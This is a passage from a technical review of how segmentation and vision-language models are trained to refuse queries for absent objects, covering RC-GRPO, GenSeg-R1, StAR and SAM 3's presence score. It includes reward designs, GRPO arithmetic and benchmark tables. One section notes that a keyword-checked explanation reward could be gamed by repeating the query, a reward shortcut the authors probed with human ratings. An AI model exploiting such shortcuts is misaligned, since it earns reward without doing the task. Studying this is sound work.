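That is still a useful result, because training on negative examples can make a model abstain even when the object is present. In *CFCamo*, supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples had this effect. As the ratio of pictures with animals to pictures without went from 3:1 to 1:3, abstention on the edited pictures rose from 49% to 100%, but detection on the originals fell from 90% to 16%. At the best ratio, the model got only 59% of pairs right. RobustSeg seems to have avoided this trade-off.

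RobustSeg also does better than SESAME on the FP-RefCOCO sets, where only the words change:

| Test set | "See" accuracy, SESAME | "See" accuracy, RobustSeg | cIoU, SESAME | cIoU, RobustSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP-RefCOCO | 79.84% | 83.37% | 57.93 | 59.57 |
| FP-RefCOCO+ | 80.00% | 83.00% | 50.81 | 52.91 |
| FP-RefCOCOg | 81.78% | 84.21% | 53.79 | 54.76 |

The edited images may not be responsible for these gains. On FP-RefCOCOg, READ, which was trained on SESAME's data without edited images, did slightly better than RobustSeg on both measures. Training RobustSeg on the same mixture without the HalluSegBench pairs would show how much the edited images add.

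## Reinforcement learning that rewards refusal

GSVA, SESAME and RobustSeg learn to refuse by imitating the correct answers in their training data. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score includes a reward for refusing a no-target query, the model can learn from its own attempts when to refuse.

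Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner used reinforcement learning without a reward for refusal. In VisionReasoner, Liu, Qu and colleagues match the predicted boxes to the true ones, and each good match adds 1/max(*N*, *K*) to the reward, where *N* is the number of true boxes and *K* the number of predicted boxes. When the object is absent, *N* is 0 and no box can match. If the model correctly predicts no boxes, *K* is also 0, so the formula divides by zero and the correct refusal has no defined score.

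### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Most of the systems in this section use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on mathematics problems. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers the same query several times. It picks each token partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A reward function gives each answer a score *r*.
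3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation: *A* = (*r* − mean)/std.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A cap on each update and a penalty for drifting from the original model keep the changes small.

Suppose the query is "the green apple" and the model draws eight boxes. Six fit the apple and score 1, and two miss it and score 0. The mean score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each good box has an advantage of 0.58 and each bad one has an advantage of −1.73.

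Suppose the query is "the banana" and the picture has no banana. A model that never refuses draws eight boxes, which all score 0. Their mean is also 0, so no answer has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the query. A refusal would have scored 1, but GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model gives.

*DeepSeekMath* found a similar limit in mathematics. When the model answered each problem many times, reinforcement learning made its most common answer correct more often, but didn't raise the chance that at least one answer was correct. The training seemed to make the model more reliable at what it could already do, without adding new abilities.

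### Forcing one refusal into the group

Yang and colleagues designed refusal-calibrated GRPO (RC-GRPO), published in August 2026, to solve this problem. Their model outputs boxes, not masks, but a box can prompt a mask decoder such as SAM 2's.

If none of the eight answers is a refusal, RC-GRPO forces one of them to be "There are none." For the absent banana, this answer scores 1 and the seven boxes score 0. The mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The refusal therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about 2.65, and each box has an advantage of −0.38.

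RC-GRPO then multiplies the advantages for absent objects by a factor α, which Yang and colleagues set to 0.5, so the refusal's advantage falls from 2.65 to 1.32. They do this because refusing is easier to learn than placing a box, and the model might otherwise refuse everything. Halving the reward instead would leave the advantage unchanged, because the mean and standard deviation would halve too.

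The rewards in the first stage of training are:

| Object | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| present | box with an IoU of at least 0.5 | 1 |
| present | worse box | 0 |
| present | refusal | −1 |
| absent | refusal | 1 |
| absent | any box | 0 |

The −1 reward makes a false refusal worse than a bad box. This matters most when the model can't find the object. If seven of eight answers are boxes that miss the object and the other is a refusal, rewards of only 0 and 1 would give all eight the same score. With the −1, the refusal's advantage is −2.65, and RC-GRPO doesn't halve it because the object is present.

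The penalty also raises how likely absence must be before refusing has a higher expected reward than answering. With rewards of only 0 and 1, a model that would find a present object 3 times in 10 does better to refuse once the chance of absence passes 23%, as in the earlier example. Half of the training queries have no target, so a model that couldn't tell which ones would do best under these rewards by refusing every time. The −1 penalty raises the threshold to 57%, and also halving the weight of absent objects raises it to about 72%. These thresholds are rough because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, but they suggest why training without the penalty and the halving leads to too many refusals.

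Under these rewards, if every box for a present object were right, a false refusal would lose the model 2 points (a score of −1 instead of 1), and a hallucinated box would lose it half a point after the halving. By the *F*/(*F* + *H*) rule, the model should refuse only when the chance that the object is absent is above 80%. That threshold seems to suit the screening clinic, but the developers of the robot with a knife would need different rewards.

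### Rewarding the explanation

In a second stage, Yang and colleagues train the model on the same 2,000 examples but also ask it to explain each refusal. They made no-target queries by changing one part of a true description, so they know what the explanation should contain. Suppose a dog is sitting in front of a woman and the query is "the dog behind the woman". The model receives a reward of 0.2 for refusing, 0.5 if its explanation contains the wrong part ("behind") and 0.3 if it contains the true part ("in front of").

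A program checks only whether these words appear. Because the query already contains the wrong part, a model could earn 0.7 out of 1 by refusing and repeating the query. Only the remaining 0.3 requires it to say what is in the picture, and the model might sometimes guess even that, since the opposite of "behind" is "in front of".

To check for such shortcuts, Yang and colleagues had people and GPT-4o rate 200 refusals on a five-point scale. People gave the explanations 3.71 for agreement with the image, compared with 2.90 for those from a model trained by supervised fine-tuning, though the explanations were still often flawed. The comparison doesn't include the first-stage model, so it can't show how much the explanation reward contributed.

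The second stage raised correct refusals on gRefCOCO's validation set from 67.6% to 71.5%. On FineCops-Ref, which supplied the training examples, correct refusals rose from 59.5% to 61.1%, and accuracy on present objects also rose slightly. Some of this improvement may come from the extra training. Running a second stage of the same length without the explanation reward would show how much.

### What refusal costs on present objects

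Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) built *FineCops-Ref*, a benchmark of detailed descriptions, many of which require the model to combine several attributes or relations. They made hard negatives by replacing or swapping words in the descriptions, and for the test set they also edited images. The negatives in the training set are all reworded descriptions, so RC-GRPO learned to refuse only from those.

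Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in several ways on 1,000 queries with a target and 1,000 without one. In the table, "present" is the share of present objects for which the model's box has an IoU of at least 0.5, and "absent" is the share of no-target queries that the model refuses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Training | Present | Absent | Overall precision |
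|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 73.6% | 5.3% | 56.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.1% | 95.4% | 46.4% |
| Supervised, two present objects per absent one | 40.5% | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 47.7% | 89.7% | 58.2% |
| DPO | 60.9% | 74.8% | 64.3% |
| GRPO | 56.9% | 80.0% | 62.5% |
| RC-GRPO | 69.6% | 61.1% | 67.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning makes the model refuse nearly every query, including most queries for objects that are present. Yang and colleagues attribute this to refusing being easier than locating an object. A refusal is always the same short sentence, while a box needs four correct numbers, and the text loss penalizes a box that is one pixel off even though it is just as good. Changing the mix of examples helps only a little. *CFCamo*'s supervised model for camouflaged animals had the same problem.

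The supervised model's refusals were also tied to its training dataset. It refused only 12.8% of no-target queries on gRefCOCO, so it hadn't become cautious in general. It may have learned to refuse descriptions in the style of FineCops-Ref. RC-GRPO's refusals carried over to gRefCOCO much better, although its training examples came from the same source.

DPO is sensitive to the choice of rejected answers. When Yang and colleagues used the base model's own misplaced boxes as the rejected answers, accuracy on present objects fell to 0.6%. They suspect the model learned to avoid writing any box.

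RC-GRPO lowers accuracy on present objects by 4 points and raises it on absent ones by 56. The drop includes both misplaced boxes and false refusals, which Yang and colleagues don't separate. The drop was larger with MiniCPM-V as the base model, where accuracy on present objects fell by 9 points, from 61.8% to 52.8%, while correct refusals rose from 1.0% to 53.8%.

### The best model depends on how many objects are absent

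In the table, RC-GRPO beats GRPO by 12.7 points on present objects but loses by 18.9 points on absent ones. These results don't support Yang and colleagues' claim that higher overall precision means a "strictly superior" model and not just a different trade-off, because a strictly superior model would do at least as well on both kinds of query.

Overall precision is an average of the two rates, and Yang and colleagues chose a test mix with three present objects for every absent one. If a share *a* of the queries have no target, then

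precision = (1 − *a*) × present + *a* × absent

RC-GRPO and GRPO are equal when 12.7 × (1 − *a*) = 18.9 × *a*, which gives *a* = 12.7/31.6, or about 40%. Above that share, plain GRPO has the higher precision. Applying the formula to other mixes gives:

| Share of absent objects | Base | Supervised | GRPO | RC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70.2% | 33.4% | 58.1% | 69.2% |
| 25% | 56.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% | 67.5% |
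| 50% | 39.5% | 62.8% | 68.5% | 65.4% |
| 66% | 28.5% | 73.2% | 72.1% | 64.0% |

Each of the four models scores highest on one of these mixes. RC-GRPO does so at 25%, the mix Yang and colleagues chose. At 5%, the model that was not trained to refuse scores highest. The last row is the mix in FineCops-Ref's full test set, which has 9,605 descriptions with a target, 9,814 reworded descriptions without one and 8,507 edited images without one. On that mix, the supervised fine-tuned model would score highest, even though it finds fewer than a third of the objects that are present.

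Yang and colleagues chose their mix because finding present objects is the core of the task. For a photo editor, whose users mostly ask for things they can see, 25% absent-object queries may even be too high. But a robot searching a house for a cup would look at many views that don't contain it.

Precision also treats all errors as equally harmful. If a hallucinated box does four times as much harm as an error on a present object, then a 25% share of absent objects matters as much as a 57% share would if both errors were equally harmful. GRPO would again be the better choice.

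RC-GRPO improved both rates for one base model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The precision figures imply that its accuracy on FineCops-Ref's present objects rose from about 65% to 67%, while its correct refusals rose from 58.3% to 71.3%. The trained version is therefore better whatever the proportion of queries for absent objects.

### How much the forced refusal helps

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the forced refusal matters less than α, although they call it essential for early training. When they removed it from the first stage and kept everything else, precision fell only from 66.6% to 65.5%. Accuracy on present objects and on absent ones each fell by about one point.

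Plain GRPO, which has no forced refusals, learned to refuse 80% of no-target queries, so it can't have stalled for long. This is probably because the base model already refused 5.3% of them. If it refuses at the same rate during training, up to 35% of groups of eight contain at least one refusal by chance, though fewer do if the refusals cluster on a few easy queries. When a chance refusal is the only refusal in its group, it gets the same advantage of 2.65 as a forced one, and reinforcing it makes later refusals more likely.

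Forcing should help more when refusals are rarer. MiniCPM-V refused only 1.0% of no-target queries before training, so at most 8% of its groups would contain a refusal. Yang and colleagues didn't report plain GRPO results for that model, though doing so would have tested their argument better.

Another solution is to sample more answers per query. *StAR*, which trains models for segmentation queries that need reasoning, found that in ordinary GRPO, more than half of the examples in a batch had groups of answers with nearly identical rewards. Its method generates 256 answers and updates the model on only 16, the eight with the highest advantages and the eight with the lowest. If each answer had a 1% chance of being a refusal, 92% of groups that size would contain at least one. Generating 16 times as many answers only about doubled the training time, because updating the model is the slow part.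 *StAR* used this method to find rare correct answers to hard queries and did not test it on refusals.

By contrast, α has a large effect. These are first-stage results on FineCops-Ref:

| α | Present | Absent | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.6% | 19.6% | 60.1% |
| 0.5 | 69.0% | 59.5% | 66.6% |
| 0.8 | 62.7% | 70.8% | 64.7% |
| 1.0 | 60.9% | 74.5% | 64.3% |

At α = 0.2, the model refuses no-target queries 14 percentage points more often than the base model and is just as accurate on present objects. Every further gain in refusals lowers that accuracy. Plain GRPO, at 56.9% and 80.0%, appears to continue this trade-off past α = 1.0. Much of RC-GRPO's lead over GRPO may therefore come from balancing the two kinds of error differently rather than from better distinguishing present objects from absent ones.

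A developer could tune α for use in a robot or a clinic, but each new value requires another training run. Developers can change a probability threshold, such as the one in VIRST-Audio, after training.

### The base model can matter more than the training

Yang and colleagues also measured how often several models refuse gRefCOCO's no-target queries:

| Model | Before training | After RC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
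| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.2% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 65.7% | not trained |

Qwen3-VL-4B without RC-GRPO refuses more no-target queries than Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with it. Its overall precision on the validation set is also higher (72.4% versus 64.9%). Switching to a newer base model may therefore improve abstention more than applying RC-GRPO.

The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL refuses less often than the 4-billion-parameter one on both gRefCOCO and FineCops-Ref, so size doesn't explain the difference. The cause is probably something in how the Qwen team trained the newer family, but these results can't show what.

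These figures cast doubt on the claim that models can't refuse because they never trained on absent objects. The claim may be true of Qwen2.5-VL, which usually draws a box even when the prompt tells it how to answer if the object doesn't exist, but it is plainly not true of Qwen3-VL. The figures also make it hard to compare refusal methods from different years, because newer methods often use newer base models.

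### GenSeg-R1 and refusal in masks

GenSeg-R1 (Hegde and colleagues, February 2026) uses GRPO to train Qwen3-VL, which reasons in writing and then outputs a box and two interior points for each object. A frozen SAM 2 turns these into masks. If the query has no target, Qwen3-VL can output a "no_target" flag, and SAM 2 then produces no mask.

They trained two versions relevant here:

- GenSeg-R1-4B learned from VisionReasoner's 7,099 examples, all with targets. Its reward covers the format of the answer and the position of the box and points.
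- GenSeg-R1-G learned from 15,285 gRefCOCO examples, some of them without a target. During training, SAM 2 draws a mask from each answer, and the reward depends on the mask's IoU. For a no-target query, the flag earns 10 points and a box is penalized.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so if the flag were the only difference between answers, 10 points would have the same effect as 1. The 10 points ensure that the flag outweighs other parts of the reward, such as points for good formatting.

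All the models in this comparison faced the same 1,000 queries from gRefCOCO's validation set:

| Model | Base model | Correct rejections | False rejections | Mean IoU on present objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenSeg-R1-G | Qwen3-VL | 295 of 358 (82.4%) | 3 of 642 (0.5%) | 76.7% |
| GenSeg-R1-4B | Qwen3-VL | 283 of 358 (79.1%) | 12 of 642 (1.9%) | 75.6% |
| Seg-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL | 0 of 358 | 0 of 642 | 69.5% |
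| Seg-Zero | Qwen2.5-VL | 0 of 358 | 0 of 642 | 66.1% |

GenSeg-R1-4B rejects 79% of the no-target queries although it never trained on one. Hegde and colleagues credit the format reward, but a simpler explanation is that the model probably inherited most of this ability from Qwen3-VL-4B. Yang and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B already refuses 77.2% of such queries. The two-point difference is little evidence that training helped, because the two measurements used different prompts and perhaps different queries. Hegde and colleagues could have measured the effect of training directly by testing the untrained model on gRefCOCO, but they tested it on RefCOCOg instead.

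Still, training only on queries with targets didn't destroy this ability, though it nearly did in *CFCamo*, where every query was the same.

Seg-R1 and Seg-Zero are built on Qwen2.5-VL, which refuses only about 6% of no-target queries when the prompt offers a way to do so. Their scores of zero therefore reflect the base model's low refusal rate as well as the lack of a reward for refusing.

Adding no-target examples and a reward for the flag seems to have reduced false rejections more clearly than it increased correct ones. GenSeg-R1-G correctly rejected 12 more queries than GenSeg-R1-4B, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 358. It made 3 false rejections, compared with 12 for GenSeg-R1-4B, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance. The two versions also differ in their other training data and in the mask reward, and Hegde and colleagues didn't test these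 changes separately.

On ReasonSeg, where every query has a target, GenSeg-R1-G's mean IoU is 65.9%, compared with 68.4% for GenSeg-R1-4B. The change in training data could explain the drop even if the model made no false rejections. But its false-rejection rate, 0.5% on gRefCOCO's fairly direct phrases, may rise on queries that need more reasoning, as SESAME's did from 3% to 10%.

### Asking for an empty list

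*StAR* extends VisionReasoner and relies on a prompt instruction for refusal instead of a special reward. In the first training stage, the prompt asks for the "most closely matched" objects, as VisionReasoner's does. In the second stage and after training, the prompt omits that phrase and includes an instruction to return an empty list if nothing matches.

*StAR* also uses majority voting. The model answers each query 32 times, and if most of the answers are empty lists, the system reports that there is no target. Voting amplifies whichever decision the model makes more often. If the model returns an empty list 60% of the time for some query, the vote comes out empty about 83% of the time. At 40%, the vote comes out empty about 9% of the time. Voting therefore reduces errors only on queries where the model is usually right about whether a target exists, and increases them where it is usually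 wrong.

The share of empty lists could also serve as a rough estimate of the probability that the object is absent. A developer might stop a robot when a fifth of the answers are empty, while a clinic might require four fifths. *StAR* uses a cut-off of one half and doesn't test others. With the 8-billion-parameter model, voting also increases the time per query from 3 seconds to about 34.

Unlike the original ReasonSeg, *StAR*'s benchmark, ReasonSeg-X, includes no-target queries that require reasoning. *StAR* describes its largest model as reliable on these queries and shows examples, but gives no rejection rate. Its main scores mix these queries with the others, so it isn't clear how well the instruction works.

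### When the reasoning finds nothing but the answer has a box

In the lion example from *RCoT-Seg*, the model correctly reasons that the video has no lion but outputs a location anyway, and SAM 2 turns that location into a mask.

This is unsurprising given the reward. For locating objects, *RCoT-Seg* gives a reward of up to 3 for format, including correctly written boxes and points, and up to 3 for accuracy. No part of the reward depends on whether the answer follows from the reasoning. Every object queried in the training data for this step was present, so ending with a box was always correct, whatever the reasoning contained.

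*RCoT-Seg* already has a step that could prevent the error. Before locating anything, the model picks a video frame and checks whether the object is visible in it. Half of the training examples for this check show frames without the object. If the check fails, the model picks another frame, up to five times. After the last attempt, the system draws a mask regardless. It could return an empty mask if every frame failed the check, but this wouldn't catch every case, since *RCoT-Seg* shows the model accepting a frame in which the object hasn't appeared yet.

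Text-only language models have a similar problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes models that detect that a question lacks necessary information but keep trying to solve it. Its method has the model judge whether the question is answerable before starting on a solution. A short round of supervised fine-tuning teaches this format, and GRPO then gives a reward of 1 for each correct abstention.

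For segmentation, the equivalent would be for the model to state whether the object is present before it writes any coordinates, and to be rewarded only if the statement and the coordinates agree. *StAR* partly does this by having the model name each object before giving its box. Reversing the order lowered gIoU on a corrected version of ReasonSeg from 69.7% to 68.2%. GSVA also depended on naming the object before choosing between [SEG] and [REJ]. Neither result shows that stating presence first would have stopped *RCoT-Seg* from locating the lion, but the change would be easy to test.

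## The presence score of SAM 3 and the prompts that mislead it

*RCoT-Seg* reasoned that there was no lion but still gave a location for one, because nothing forced the two outputs to agree. SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, links presence and location by estimating the probability that the named thing is anywhere in the image and multiplying each candidate object's score by that probability.

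SAM 3 takes a short noun phrase, such as "green apple" or "striped cat", and returns a separate mask for every object that matches it. The phrase can include one or two attributes, but it can't pick out one object by its position or its relation to others, as "the apple on the plate" does. A no-target query therefore names a missing object or gives a present object the wrong attribute. SAM 3 is a detector with about 850 million parameters and generates no text, so it can't default to a templated answer and doesn't need a rejection token.

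### One score for the whole image

SAM 3 gets from a phrase to its masks in four steps:

1. An image encoder and a text encoder turn the picture and the phrase into vectors, and a further network combines them, so that the image features depend on the phrase.
2. A decoder starts from 200 learned vectors. Each one gathers information from the image and proposes a candidate object, with a box, a mask and a score for how well it matches the phrase.
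3. One more learned vector, the presence token, passes through the decoder beside the candidates. A small network turns it into the presence score, the estimated probability that the phrase applies to anything in the image.
4. SAM 3 multiplies each candidate's score by the presence score and keeps the candidates whose product is above 0.5.

In symbols, with the vertical bar meaning "given that":

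P(candidate matches) = P(phrase applies somewhere) × P(candidate matches | phrase applies somewhere)

Suppose the phrase is "green apple" and the picture shows one. The best candidate scores 0.95 and the presence score is 0.9, so their product is 0.855 and SAM 3 draws the mask. Now suppose the picture has only red apples and a green pear. The pear's candidate might still score 0.95, because the pear is where a green apple would most likely be if the picture had one. But the presence score is 0.1, so the product is 0.095 and SAM 3 returns nothing.

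SAM 3 multiplies each candidate's score by the presence score. Neither can exceed 1, so a presence score below the 0.5 threshold rejects the query regardless of the candidates' scores. A moderate presence score removes only the weaker candidates. If three green apples score 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7, all three pass when the presence score is 0.9. When it is 0.6, a candidate needs at least 0.83, so the third apple is dropped.

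*SAM 3* justifies the design by arguing that the two judgements need different information. Deciding what is in a picture often requires clues from the whole scene, while placing a mask requires close attention to one region, and a candidate trained to do both may do each less well. A shared score also reduces the risk of hallucinated masks, which grows with the number of candidates, because a single low presence score rejects every candidate. Without a shared score, if each of 200 candidates had a 0.5% chance of wrongly passing the threshold, and these errors were independent, 63% of no-target queries would produce at least one hallucinated mask. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure would be lower.

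Developers can also override the presence score. If a picture certainly contains apples and the task is to count them, developers can set the score to 1 so that the count depends only on the individual candidates' scores.

### Why candidates learn only from phrases that apply

Most detectors of this type are trained to give every candidate a low score when a phrase matches nothing in the image. SAM 3 computes the candidates' matching loss only when the phrase matches something, but it trains the presence score on every phrase.

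This follows from the formula, in which a candidate's score is the probability that it is a green apple, given that the picture contains one. A picture without a green apple doesn't meet that condition, so there is no correct score to train on. Pushing the scores down anyway would teach each candidate to judge presence from its own small region, a task the presence token was added to take over. It would also count absence twice, once in each factor.

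The drawback is that a candidate's score means little without the presence score. A developer who set the presence score to 1 for a phrase that doesn't apply could get a high-scoring mask on the pear, because training never penalized that candidate for scoring high when the phrase was absent from the image.

### SA-Co, where most phrases match nothing

Meta built the SA-Co (Segment Anything with Concepts) datasets to train and test SAM 3. The main training set pairs 5.2 million images with 4 million different phrases. Of its 146 million image-phrase pairs, 88.5% have no target, compared with about 12% of the expressions in gRefCOCO.

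Many of these are hard negatives. To make them, Meta's researchers took a phrase that was true of the image and looked up its neighbours in a catalogue of 22 million concepts drawn from Wikidata, so "gray Siamese cat" might lead to "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua". A language model suggested more phrases for things that look similar. The researchers then ran the version of SAM 3 they had at the time on each suggestion, and kept the suggestion only if the model wrongly drew a mask that overlapped the original object. Human or AI checkers confirmed that the phrase was false of the image.

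Because so many training queries have no target, SAM 3's presence score may be too low for ordinary users' queries. This bias is the reverse of GSVA's, and the same correction applies. If SAM 3 was trained on the proportions in this dataset and half of a user's phrases have a target, a presence score of 0.3 corresponds to a probability of about 77% that the target is present, but SAM 3 would return nothing.

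SAM 3 does at least let developers choose how high the presence score must be. The robot with a knife would need a score of at least 0.8, while the screening clinic should accept anything above 0.2. The clinic would have to test the presence score separately, because the standard rule multiplies it by each candidate object's match score and applies a cutoff of 0.5 to the product, which rejects every query with a presence score below 0.5. Both would first need to check the scores against their own images.

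### IL_MCC, pmF1 and cgF1

The main test set, SA-Co/Gold, has 168,900 image-phrase pairs, and 84.4% of them have no target. A model that always abstained would therefore be right 84% of the time. To account for this, *SAM 3* uses the image-level Matthews correlation coefficient (IL_MCC), which measures how closely the model's decisions about presence correlate with the truth. It runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (always right).

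Drawing any mask counts as deciding that the object is present, even if the mask is in the wrong place. Let *TP* be the number of present objects the model accepts, *FN* the number it rejects, *TN* the number of absent ones it rejects and *FP* the number it accepts. Then

IL_MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

Here are some results for 100 queries, 16 with a target and 84 without:

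| Behaviour | N-acc | T-acc | IL_MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 100% | 0% | 0 (by convention) |
| Rejects 2 present, accepts 3 absent | 96% | 88% | 0.82 |
| Rejects 0 present, accepts 6 absent | 93% | 100% | 0.82 |
| Rejects 1 present, accepts 1 absent | 99% | 94% | 0.93 |

The second and third rows have the same IL_MCC, but a clinic would much prefer the third, so IL_MCC can't replace N-acc and T-acc. IL_MCC also changes with the mix of queries. At the rates in the second row, it would fall from 0.82 to 0.71 if 94% of the queries had no target, as in the larger SA-Co/Silver set.

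The second measure, positive micro F1 (pmF1), uses only queries with a target. It matches the predicted masks to the true ones and counts a match as correct if the IoU reaches a set level. Suppose a picture has three green apples, and the model finds two of them and also marks a leaf. The result is two correct masks, one false mask and one missed apple, so F1 is 2 × 2/(2 × 2 + 1 + 1), or 0.67. "Micro" means adding up the counts from all images before dividing. The final score, usually given as a percentage, is the average over ten IoU levels from 0.5 to 0.95.

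The main score multiplies the two and is called classification-gated F1:

cgF1 = 100 × pmF1 × IL_MCC

With pmF1 as a fraction, perfect masks earn nothing if the model's decisions about presence are no better than chance.

All three measures use only predictions with a confidence above 0.5. Average precision, the usual measure for detectors, instead measures how well a model ranks its predictions across all thresholds. A model can rank them well even if its useful threshold is 0.2 for apples and 0.7 for buses, but a user with a new phrase wouldn't know which threshold to choose. A fixed threshold penalizes such a model. Average precision also needs many examples of each category, while most of the tens of thousands of phrases here appear only once in the test set.

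### Hard negatives matter more than the presence head

Meta's researchers tested the presence head (the token and its small network) by training a model with it and one without:

| Version | IL_MCC | pmF1 | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No presence head | 0.77 | 65.4 | 50.7 |
| Presence head | 0.82 | 63.4 | 52.2 |

The presence head improves judgements of presence, but pmF1, the score on present objects, falls by two points. *SAM 3* describes pmF1 as a measure of localization, but false rejections lower it too, because every object in a wrongly rejected image counts as missed. The presence head may therefore have made the masks slightly worse, or it may have rejected some images that did contain the object, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

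Computing the candidates' loss only for phrases that apply to the image also helped, raising cgF1 from 52.2 to 54.0 in a separate comparison of models with a presence head. Most of the gain came from pmF1, which rose from 64.2 to 65.5, while IL_MCC rose from 0.81 to 0.82. Training the product of the two scores raised cgF1 slightly more, to 54.9. Meta's researchers didn't use that version because its two scores are calibrated only as a pair, so a developer can't set one of them to 1.

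The number of hard negatives per training image made a much larger difference:

| Hard negatives per image | IL_MCC | pmF1 | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 | 39.4 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 | 41.8 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 | 43.0 |

Three quarters of the gain in IL_MCC comes from the first five. The score on present objects barely changes, so the extra rejections seem to have done little harm, unlike those of *CFCamo*'s supervised model.

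These models were smaller, trained for less time and had no presence head, so their scores can't be compared directly with those in the first table. But the score rose by 0.24 with the data and by only 0.05 with the presence head, which suggests that the data accounted for most of the improvement. Kim and colleagues' results on gRefCOCO followed the same pattern. Meta's researchers say the presence head is especially effective when training includes difficult negatives, but neither table includes a test of the two together.

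The gain is large partly because the test includes the same kind of hard negatives as the training data, such as "tabby cat" for an image of a Siamese. The gain might be smaller on phrases that people mistype or misremember.

### The gap to human annotators

The final SAM 3 has an IL_MCC of 0.82 on SA-Co/Gold, compared with 0.94 for human annotators. In the example of 100 queries, that is roughly the difference between five errors and two. OWLv2, the strongest of the other detectors tested, has an IL_MCC of 0.57, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, has 0.29. On cgF1, SAM 3 scores 54.1 and the human annotators score 72.8.

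SAM 3 scores close to humans in crowded scenes (0.90 against 0.94) but much lower than them on phrases with attributes (0.76 against 0.95). The attribute test includes phrases with one word swapped, such as "red rose" for a picture of a pink rose. A phrase with a wrong detail is harder to reject than one that names a missing object, as Yang and colleagues also found with bounding boxes.

The human figure is partly an estimate, because most hard negatives have only one annotation. For those, Meta's researchers collected a second opinion on about 1,000 image-phrase pairs in each of the seven subject areas and extrapolated. Many phrases have annotations from three people, and the human score compares the two that agree best. SAM 3's output is likewise compared with whichever of the three annotations fits it best. On these phrases, human agreement about presence is 0.99 for the best pairs but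 only 0.87 for random pairs, so people often disagree about whether a phrase applies at all.

Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), announced in March, does not appear to change these results. It replaces SAM 3 and tracks up to 16 objects in a video in one pass, and the gains Meta describes are in speed and tracking. It also has a newly trained detector, but the updated version of *SAM 3* gives only video results for it. Compared with the same tracker using the old detector, cgF1 stays at 30.5 on one test and falls slightly on the other two, from 53.5 to 52.9 and from 36.5 to 36.3. Since cgF1 depends on IL_MCC, much more accurate presence prediction would probably have raised these scores.

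### CAFE: the object stays and its attributes change

SA-Co's negatives pair ordinary pictures with false phrases. *From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests SAM 3 on pictures edited to make a false phrase seem plausible. Its benchmark, CAFE (Counterfactual Attribute Factuality Evaluation), keeps the object's position and outline but changes its surface, surroundings or material. HalluSegBench also uses edited pictures, but it replaces the object with another.

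Each of the 2,146 images comes with a correct phrase and a misleading one:

| Edit | Images | Example | Correct phrase | Misleading phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 1,111 | a suitcase painted with a giraffe's pattern | "suitcase" | "giraffe" |
| Context | 593 | a teddy bear placed in a snowy landscape | "teddy bear" | "polar bear" |
| Material | 442 | a dove turned into a crystal sculpture | "amethyst crystal" | "living dove" |

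Gemini 3 wrote the editing instructions, and an image-editing model carried them out. For context edits, the instructions required every pixel of the object to stay the same and forbade adding anything the misleading phrase might describe. For surface edits, the new pattern had to look like paint or a printed cover, and the object's shape had to stay the same.

People then discarded more than 95% of the 48,423 results, keeping an image only if at least two of three reviewers approved it. The reviewers judged the quality of the edit and the phrases, not whether a model had failed on the image, so the error rates are not inflated by selecting pictures that fooled SAM 3. But the pictures were deliberately deceptive, so the rates are a poor guide to how often SAM 3 errs on ordinary photographs.

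### What SAM 3 accepts

SAM 3 drew a mask for 10.3% of the misleading phrases after surface edits, 7.9% after context edits and 66.3% after material edits. Nearly all of these masks fell on the edited object, so the model found the right object but accepted a wrong description of it. The mask boundaries were also accurate, since raising the IoU required to count as "on the object" from 0.3 to 0.7 changed the rates very little.

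Liang and colleagues don't list how often SAM 3 accepted the correct phrases, but their figures determine it. Every image contributes one correct phrase and one misleading one, so the IL_MCC and the share of misleading phrases accepted leave only one possible value:

| Edit | IL_MCC | Misleading phrases accepted | Correct phrases accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 0.78 | 10.3% | 88% |
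| Context | 0.86 | 7.9% | 94% |
| Material | −0.24 | 66.3% | 42% |
| All | 0.59 | 21.2% | 80% |

When an object's material has been changed, SAM 3 accepts the misleading phrase more often than the correct one, which makes the correlation negative. The model seems to rely far more on shape than on material. In 37.8% of these images, it makes both errors on the same object, for example by marking it for "living dove" but not for "amethyst crystal".

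The low figure for context is encouraging. It suggests that SAM 3 relies little on the surrounding scene, unlike LISA in Li and colleagues' tests, and seldom segments a teddy bear as a polar bear because of the snow. But the two tests differ in that CAFE's new background suits the misleading phrase and not the object, while HalluSegBench keeps the old background, which still suits the missing object.

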